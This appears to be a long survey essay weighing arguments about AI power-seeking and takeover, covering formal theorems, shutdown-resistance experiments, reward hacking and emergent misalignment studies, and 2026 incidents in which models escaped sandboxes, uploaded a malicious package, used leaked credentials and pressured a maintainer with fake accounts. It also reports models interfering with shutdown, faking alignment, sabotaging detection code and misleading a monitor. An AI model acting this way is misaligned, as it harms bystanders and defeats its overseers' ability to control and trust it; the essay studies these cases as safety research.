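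Turner and colleagues define power, roughly, as the average reward an agent could obtain across all the goals it might have. They leave out the reward for the agent's present state, which it cannot change. An agent that goes left gets a single draw, which averages 1/2. An agent that goes right gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so going right also gives it more power.

The theorem does not need random draws. Any set of rewards, such as 9 for room A and 1, 2 and 3 for the others, can be shuffled among the rooms in 24 ways. The 9 stays on A in 6 of these and moves behind the right door in the other 18. In general, if the final outcomes down one path include a relabeled copy of those down another, at least as many shuffles favor the larger set as favor the smaller. This is what "most reward functions" means in the theorem. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most ways of assigning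 rewards make it optimal not to die immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The number of states and actions is finite, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that no other rule can beat.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, so it does not mind waiting.
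- The larger set of outcomes really does contain a copy of the smaller one.
- Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally, whether or not any developer would ever produce it.

Whether an agent seeks power depends heavily on how much it values later rewards. An agent that cares only about its next step ignores the rooms beyond the hall, so with random rewards it is as likely to go left as right. More power is also not always worth having. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route keeps three destinations open and another keeps two, but the route with three is a detour for most goals and is optimal for only a third of them.

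They say they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They conjecture that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorem does not establish this, and an agent that walks through the right-hand door takes nothing from anyone.

### From useful to likely

When used as a forecast, the theorem faces the same objection as MIRI's counting argument, which is that developers do not pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

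Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A man with those numbers swapped would think robbing her was mildly good and helping her was terrible. Such a man is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become him. The number of other crimes Thorstad might have valued doesn't make that any more likely. Likewise, if an AI has learned a fair amount about morality during training, we can infer little about its actual goal from the number of terrible goals it might have had.

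He also describes a trick that he calls Dreamland, in which developers replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states. The agent can wander about there counting sheep, but it can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most goals now favor going to Dreamland. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a clever agent would see that counting sheep forever is no better than being off, then counting states is a bad way to predict its behavior.

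I find this convincing as an objection to the counting, but it doesn't apply to Russell's argument about the robot. The robot wants coffee, and it can't get any in Dreamland. Russell starts from a particular goal and considers what would frustrate it, so the number of states doesn't matter.

Thorstad's broader complaint is that people conflate three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, hardly anyone tries to take over the world. A pessimist can answer that people hold back because they care about others, which a misaligned AI might not. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument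 depend on what training leads the AI to care about, which we can't infer from instrumental convergence.

*Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, partly supports the pessimists. Gallow assumes that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, however the choice is set up. But Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance and actions that allow more choices later and, in many situations, tends to keep its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology.

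Gallow's example of Russian roulette shows that keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Sia can safely end the game or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible plans than stopping, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

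The argument that an AI would probably seek power because power is useful also ignores the drawbacks of seeking it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people reply that the drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about Sia's desires. This answer seems to overlook that a machine that can gain resources faster and with less risk of failure gives up less of almost anything it might want.

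For many goals, seeking power would not be worth the effort. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would just delay the milk. LeCun similarly remarks that the robot loses interest in survival once the coffee arrives. Whether an AI would seek power therefore depends largely on whether developers build systems with long-term goals. Tarsney expects them to build increasingly agentic systems, because an AI that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labor and could be worth a great deal of money.

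### What survives the criticism

Tarsney thinks the critics have shown that the usual arguments are incomplete, but he also thinks there is some truth in the central idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it could bring about, including results it could only make more or less probable. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra options improve the agent's chances of success whatever its goal, as more money or computing power might, it is almost certain to choose the first.

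Survival nearly fits this pattern. A machine gives up few options by staying on, because it can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing.

Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals would prefer. An agent satisfied by nearly any outcome mostly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent satisfied by only a few outcomes wants the means to bring those about. These are different kinds of power, and someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict which kind it will want.

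The prediction that an AI will seek power becomes much stronger when the AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it liked. Tarsney concludes that most agents of the kind he models would be tempted by such power, unless they can expect very good results without it or the downsides of seeking it are too great. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI will do.

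LeCun's claims about physical vulnerability and defensive machines matter here because, if he is right that other systems could always defeat a rogue AI, a rogue AI has less reason to seek power. Optimists who expect a balance of power and pessimists who expect one system to pull far ahead could accept all of Tarsney's mathematics and still disagree about the danger. Tarsney also points out that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power is more than enough to worry about, so a pessimist doesn't need near-certainty.

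Defenders have also tried to make the argument without assuming that goals are drawn at random. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) argues that the possibility of a human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goals are, and that Gallow's objection to drawing goals at random therefore does not apply. But it concedes that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An AI with a slight reason to disable its off switch might have a much stronger reason to leave it alone.

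Critics dispute even the bias that Gallow considers most plausible, the tendency to keep one's desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If they are right, an AI could let people correct it without making a mistake in its reasoning. That would remove one theoretical obstacle to LeCun's plan to correct AI later, though an AI might still resist.

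### Do language models resist being switched off?

Researchers have also tested language models for this behavior, first by asking them questions. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models with more training on human feedback expressed more desire to avoid shutdown. But a model's answers to a questionnaire may not reliably predict how it acts.

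In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested behavior instead, running more than 100,000 trials in which 13 leading models were given tasks in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interfered with the mechanism to finish a task. The highest rate in any one case was 97%, despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

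In 2026, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to decide whether new software should replace old software, and varied which of the two the model was supposed to be. A model shows a bias toward self-preservation if it exaggerates the cost of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same cost when it would be the replacement. Because the test measures inconsistency, it works even if nobody knows whether the upgrade is a good idea. Also in 2026, Potter and colleagues studied cases in which models acted to preserve a different model.

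The results are some evidence against the view that machines will resist shutdown only if engineers deliberately build in the drive, since developers presumably did not set out to make models that interfere with shutdown. But the results don't show that the models reasoned that they had to survive to achieve a goal, as Russell's robot would. Training that rewards finished tasks could instead give a model a habit of working around anything that interrupts it. In the steering study, a small model chooses between the words KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios, and the paper cautions that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or an intention.

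Skeptics can also object that the scenarios are staged. Researchers write a scene in which a machine faces replacement, and the model was trained on a great deal of fiction in which such machines fight back, so it may just be continuing the story. Role-play would explain why a model protects itself, and perhaps why it protects another model when its own task doesn't obviously require it. It is a less natural explanation when the model is doing an ordinary job and has clear instructions to allow the shutdown. Even a model that is role-playing can do damage if it is connected to real tools.

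The explanations lead to different predictions. If a model resists shutdown only to finish its task, it should stop resisting once the task is done, as LeCun said of the coffee robot. If it is acting out a story about a threatened machine, removing the dramatic details should reduce its resistance, but finishing the task may not. If it has learned a habit of completing tasks, it should also resist other interruptions, including ones that don't threaten the model.

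## Does training give AI systems lasting care for people?

A goal, a role or a habit could lead a model to work around its off switch, and training could produce any of them. Engineers train a language model to produce some outputs rather than others, and it ends up with whatever motives that process happens to create. LeCun trusts engineers to give AI the goals they choose, but they do not write a language model's goals into its code.

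### How developers make a model

Developers start with a neural network, a program with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. They feed it text that people have written, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers so that the fragment the author wrote becomes slightly more probable. After practice on trillions of fragments, the network can write a convincing letter of condolence or ransom note. It has to learn about cruelty as thoroughly as kindness, because it has to predict text from both cruel and kind people. This stage therefore teaches the network to imitate care but gives it little reason to prefer care to anything else.

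Developers next train the model on ratings, a method that Christiano helped invent at OpenAI. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Because the raters see only the answers, this training could make the model care about the people it talks to, make it want approval, or simply teach it to sound caring.

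The model also practices on tasks that software can check, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests. Training strengthens the behavior behind its successful attempts, including patience and ingenuity. The interests of people outside the task don't affect the score unless a developer includes them. If the tests are flawed, training also strengthens reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developers intended. Companies add exercises that reward good conduct, and the stages of training overlap in practice.

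At every stage, training responds to what the model does, not why it does it. A waiter who likes his customers and one who wants tips can behave alike and earn the same on an ordinary evening, so their manager can't tell from the tips which of them would run after a customer who had left a wallet behind.

Both sides accept that today's models usually behave well. They disagree mainly about how far this predicts what much more capable models would do. Those models would have options that today's lack, such as a real chance to take power, and developers can't safely include such a chance in training.

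### Do models get the aims that training selects for?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they don't, and compare training with evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it didn't make people care about passing on genes. It gave them a taste for sweet food and sex, and when they became clever enough they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Carlsmith restates the argument of their book roughly as follows:

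1. Present methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. The world that an AI with such drives would most want is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligence with such drives could take over the world and remake it to suit them.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that this thesis depends on an analogy and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The analogy shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce minds that want another, but not how often that happens or how large the difference will be in a system that people design and test.

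Carlsmith also points out that natural selection could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean from human text before most of the training that shapes its behavior, so those concepts can become its motives. He thinks this early understanding makes it more likely, though not certain, that these concepts will guide what the model does.

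He also complains that pessimists often treat bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior in them as evidence that it is easy. This is a fair point about how people learn from evidence, but it doesn't make good and bad behavior equally important, since a single failure by a superintelligence could be permanent.

### Counting the goals that fit

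MIRI's counting argument covers all the goals an AI could have. Another version counts only the goals that would lead to good behavior in training. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. An AI might behave well in training because it cares about people, because it wants high scores, or because it wants something else and is waiting for a chance to get it. Researchers call the last kind of AI a schemer. A schemer could want almost anything, so there are far more possible goals of this kind than of the other two.

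As a toy example, suppose that a rule must answer yes or no in every situation, and that training settles the answer in all but ten. Each unsettled situation doubles the number of rules that fit the training perfectly, so there are 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, such rules. Only one of them gives the intended answer in all ten situations.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). Their main reply is that the same reasoning would prove that machine learning doesn't work. If all 1,024 rules were equally likely, each new situation would be a coin toss, and a program trained to recognize cats would do no better than chance on new photographs. Such programs actually do very well, so training must favor some rules heavily over others, and we can't learn which ones by counting.

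This reply leaves the simple counting argument very weak. Carlsmith, whose 2023 report on scheming Belrose and Pope were criticizing, had relied more on a vaguer version. He argued that many kinds of schemer would do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously until we know why training would avoid producing them. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish how likely scheming is.

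Pessimists can also point to cases where training favored the wrong rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end, still playing skillfully but pursuing the wrong goal. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Optimists can find this easy fix reassuring, but pessimists will answer that the researchers knew to vary the coin's position, whereas nobody can list every situation that a superintelligence will face.

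*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that an AI doing original science would have to learn new facts and skills as it worked. Even if its developers tested it thoroughly, the AI that finished the research would differ from the one they tested.

### Christiano's graders

Christiano's argument of November 2026 concerns one wrong aim that training rewards, so it doesn't depend on how many goals are possible. Developers want a model to help people, but they reward it for getting a high score from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. Whenever the grader makes a mistake that the model can exploit, a model that aims for a high score does better than one that tries to help. Christiano worries that models are therefore learning to satisfy graders.

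A model that can't repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. A careful grader will catch that and lower the score. But the model may learn from this either to leave the tests alone or to cheat only in ways that this grader misses, and the grader would see the same behavior in both cases. Telling the two apart gets harder as models take on work that their graders understand less well. A superintelligence that still pursued high scores might do best by taking control of whatever produces them.

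According to Patel, Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AIs will find a solution while improving one another. An optimist could accept most of this and expect each generation to help grade the next. The disagreement is about whether graders can improve as fast as the models they grade.

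### Safe AI without human motives

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that future AIs will have strange motives, but he rejects the conclusion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his view, they ask whether an AI's favorite future would be good for people. He asks instead whether the AI would turn down opportunities to seize power. An AI with strange ideas about the best possible world could still turn them down.

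Carlsmith breaks an AI's decision to go rogue into four parts. Three can weigh against it: how satisfied the AI is with its best legitimate option, how unwilling it is to do what a takeover requires, and how much it fears failing. The fourth, its ambition, is how much it wants the power at stake, and this weighs in favor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind with many drives will probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this shows only that the AI would have some ambition. To conclude that it would attempt a takeover, they have to assume that it would have almost no reason to hold back.

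The unwillingness Carlsmith wants to train applies to actions, not their results. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible in the world might lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow. An AI with the kind of honesty he has in mind would check whether what it was about to say was a lie, and if so wouldn't say it. Similarly, it would obey an instruction to shut down even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterward. Russell's coffee robot has no motive of this kind, which is why pressing the button makes sense for it.

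These motives would not have to match human ones exactly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which leads to honest behavior throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. How dangerous this is depends on whether the AI ever meets those cases and what it does in them. Programs that recognize cats also make mistakes that no person would make, but people can still rely on them for most purposes.

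Carlsmith acknowledges weak points in his plan. An AI that pursues a long-term goal and will not lie may look for a way to seize power without lying. Its ambition will override scruples that are too weak, while scruples that are too strong may make it too timid to be useful. The plan also requires that the AI isn't faking its good behavior, and that this behavior carries over from situations where it can't go rogue to situations where it can. If AIs are smarter than people and have alien drives, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on them to refuse power. His optimism is mostly about less capable systems, which he hopes will do much of the research needed to make later ones safe. He wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic and was speaking only for himself.

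### What bad training teaches

Experiments have tested how training a model in one area affects its behavior in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with code that contains a security flaw and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to those questions. On a wider set of questions, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 6% of the time.

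In a control experiment, the user in each example explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was the same, but training on it produced almost no malice. The model seems to have learned less from the code than from what it implied about the assistant that wrote it. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The trained model gave malicious answers when the phrase was present but almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would likely have missed the problem.

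Pessimists infer that a few thousand examples could overturn a model's good character in a way nobody intended. For optimists, the lesson is that a model's traits come in bundles, so training it to be decent in some situations should make it more decent in others. Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, gave the optimistic view some support in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and they restored good behavior with a few hundred benign examples. Both inferences fit the results, but the two sides disagree about whether developers will know which character their training is encouraging.

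Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad training data. In late 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat makes a program exit early so that the tests appear to have passed.

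The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it started to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, in half of its responses it reasoned about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. In another test, they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Further training on ratings made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it kept misbehaving when it worked on tasks by itself.

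The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75–90%. This fits Betley's result with the security class, because cheating with permission implies little about the cheater's character.

An optimist can point out that the researchers found an easy fix and had to supply the cheats themselves. Because they supplied the cheats, the study can't be used to estimate how often the problem would arise unaided. A pessimist will worry more that training on ratings improved behavior in exactly the kind of conversation that testers examine most. The easy fix is also less reassuring if developers might not notice the cheating they need to permit.

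In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on examples of fairly harmless cheating, in which the rules were gamed in small tasks such as writing poems, and the model went on to express wishes to rule as a dictator. But the examples may have left the model to infer from fiction what kind of character it was supposed to be, because someone who games the rules for a poem might do many worse things, or none.

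### The break-ins of 2026

LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes when models from several companies entered outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, examines why the company's own models left their sandboxes in four incidents. In each, a Claude model was trying to find a hidden piece of data by hacking a fictional target. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. None of the models had the cyber safeguards that Anthropic's released models have.

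Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably run by security companies that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked from one of these systems to enter its owner's live database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet was simulated.

Anthropic doubted that Mythos 5 had reasoned honestly in concluding that it was in a simulation. When other copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the incident, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model said that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about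 11% without the signs, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays in both cases. It gave up the original route only when it received a message saying outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company but assumed that it had permission, because the company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. In replays, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. That rate fell to 23% when a banner said that access was not permitted, and to zero when its instructions prohibited it. An internal research model broke into several outside systems before recognizing a real company's name and stopping. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of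 the time, so its original decision to stop may not reflect a reliable conscience. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it then broke into a stranger's machine.

Anthropic calls the behavior misaligned and says it showed biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuing a task. The company found no attempt to hide evidence and no aims beyond the task. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

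An optimist would see these agents as capable but careless, since they usually stop when clearly told to. Their task was to hack things, which hardly any user asks for. A pessimist would say that someone who cared about strangers would have needed less telling. Mythos 5 obeyed a reminder to leave other systems alone 90% of the time right after reading it, but only 40% of the time after three more steps of its own work. The two disagree about whether this kind of recklessness is a defect that more training will remove, or a sign that training on tasks makes AI systems put finishing the task ahead of other people. Either way, an AI that will harm bystanders to finish a job isn't benign, even if it has no secret plans.

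A separate incident makes the charitable reading harder to defend. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately turned on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

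Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model again gave bad reasons for believing its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Models from other companies showed similar faults, though less prominently.

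### Better results from newer models

Anthropic simulated the task on which Mythos 5 had attacked PyPI. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, seems to be better still. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

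An optimist will say that in engineering, something normally breaks, people study it, and the next version is safer. When Anthropic examined its own training, it found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but the fault did not become more common as training on tasks went on, and adding more exercises in good conduct made it rarer on a test that the training hadn't covered. These results give the optimist some support, and they are also some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on tasks always makes models worse.

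Pessimists doubt the measurements of alignment. In the system card for Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic judged it better aligned than nearly all earlier Claude models. Anthropic later admitted that its testing before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. By the time of Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

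### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, that is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could weaken the evidence. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves one time in twenty when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 out of 100 trials, only the other four can reveal the misbehavior, and there is about an 81% chance that it behaves well in all four. If it suspects a test in only 30 trials, the chance that it behaves well in all of the other 70 is less than 3%.

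The example assumes the worst about the model. A model can consider that something might be a test without believing it is, and one with good motives would behave the same way whether or not it was being tested. Anthropic asks Claude to do this in its published principles. So the 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is faking good behavior, but it does make the good results weaker evidence that it isn't.

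How much a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence depends on whether the suspicion changes what the model does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or of whether it made the model behave better or worse. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that this model's suspicion rose sharply in scenarios about shutdown and working with little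 supervision, where misbehavior would matter most.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also look worse than it is, because it may do things that it would never do to real people, just as a person might rob a bank in a video game. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI attack, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 made the same claim when it was on the real internet, where it was false. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model says that its surroundings are simulated.

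According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests. More realistic tests would help settle this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for sabotage in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company, and separately measured whether the models could tell such scenarios from real use. If misbehavior stayed equally rare as models became less likely to suspect a test, the optimists' reading of the Mythos 5.2 results would be much stronger.

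Another way around the problem is to monitor models during real work. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth, which exclude the one involving Opus 4.6. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the same kinds of behavior. Another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning convinced the AI monitor that the internet was simulated.

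## Would economic incentives protect people from an AI that cared little about them?

An AI that came out of training with little concern for people might still leave them alone, because it would gain almost nothing by harming them or would gain more by trading with them. Some optimists rely on this. Others who say that incentives will keep people safe mean that companies have good commercial reasons not to build a dangerous AI. The two claims need separate evidence, because a careful company could still lose control of an AI that had no reason to spare anyone, and an AI built by a reckless company might still benefit from peace.

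### The price of a little sunlight

Earth receives roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar panels, a structure that physicists call a Dyson sphere, it could leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth and still collect almost all of the Sun's energy.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky replies to people who think the sheer size of the solar system makes AI safe. He argues that an AI would still lose something by letting sunlight through to Earth, even if the loss were small. The fraction of the sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to the $170 billion fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, comes to about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who would like it, and his wealth alone gives him no reason to. Yudkowsky is right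 that the solar system's size doesn't make AI safe, because an AI that was completely indifferent to people would have no reason to let the sunlight through.

Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that an indifferent AI would have some reason to get rid of people. It could use the energy in living things, and people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival. Soares compares people with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses exist because people like them.

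Christiano objected in the comments on Soares's post that this argument works only if the AI doesn't care about people at all. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that to preserve the environment or honor gods they don't believe in. Even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh the AI's gain. Christiano expects minds to have messy preferences and sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. He still thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, mostly because AIs might be fighting people or each other at the time.

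Soares had already argued in the post that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He replied to Christiano that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. But he suspects it would then build an improved version of what it liked about us, and the original humans would die.

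Both sides agree that an AI that wanted to keep people alive would have the resources to do so. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 8 billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The two sides disagree about whether an unaligned AI would want to keep people alive, which depends on what training leads it to want.

The argument that slight care would be enough also has a gap, because a tiny share of an AI's resources may be an enormous amount. If an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy. If it valued its last galaxy as much as its first, it would save people only if it valued them more than a galaxy. But if each extra galaxy mattered less to it, as each extra million does to a billionaire, it might save people even if it cared about them only slightly. Christiano's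 comparison with human spending assumes that AIs would value resources as the billionaire does, but nobody knows whether they would.

Ryan Greenblatt goes through the costs in more detail in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks the main expense would be delay. An AI expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat along the way, and avoiding that would probably slow it by less than a month. Over the long run he puts the cost at well under a billionth of the AI's resources. He then lists cases in which slight care would not save people:

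- The AI is impatient, so that a month's delay matters a great deal to it.
- Several AIs are racing each other, and any that stopped to protect people would fall behind.
- The AI never gets around to it, as large organizations often fail to do cheap things that are nobody's priority.

Greenblatt guesses that in about 85% of takeovers, the misaligned AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and that in about a fifth of those, the motive would fail to protect them. He also expects some people to die in the takeover itself, and thinks a few AIs might want people dead. He expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. These figures are rough and apply only if a takeover happens.

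Survival might also be unpleasant. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cared very slightly about people could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, since preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping its inhabitants alive. Christiano and Greenblatt both argue that a takeover might leave people alive, but they still consider it a disaster.

### What the theory of trade guarantees

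An AI that cared nothing for people might still have a use for them. Two centuries ago the economist David Ricardo showed that someone can gain by trading even with a person who is worse at everything. This requires only comparative advantage, which means that each side can make something while giving up less than the other would to make it.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with made-up numbers. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, whereas the person could make only one. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, both gain. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

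Now suppose the AI can take the person's 10,000 joules of energy, enough to make 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers. Trading for one video saves it 10 joules, so robbery is worth a thousand times as much as that trade. Ricardo's theorem only compares trading with each side keeping to itself and using its own resources. According to *Comparative advantage and AI*, the theorem assumes that both traders have the option of being left alone, and it doesn't rule out that one could do better by killing the other and taking what they own.

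The theorem doesn't guarantee a living wage either. The AI would never pay more than 20 joules for a video, because it could make one itself for that. A person would need 10,000 joules to make the same video, so one who had to buy energy would starve. As *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains, comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, but not what anyone gets paid.

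A person who owned the 10,000 joules would be much better off, because they could stop making videos and sell the energy to the AI for up to 2,000 hamburgers. In this example human labor is worth almost nothing to the AI but human property is worth a great deal, so whether people do very well or very badly depends on whether the AI respects their property. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the European settlement of America, where Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. The colonists took the land even though they traded with Native Americans for centuries, above all for furs.

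### What people would earn

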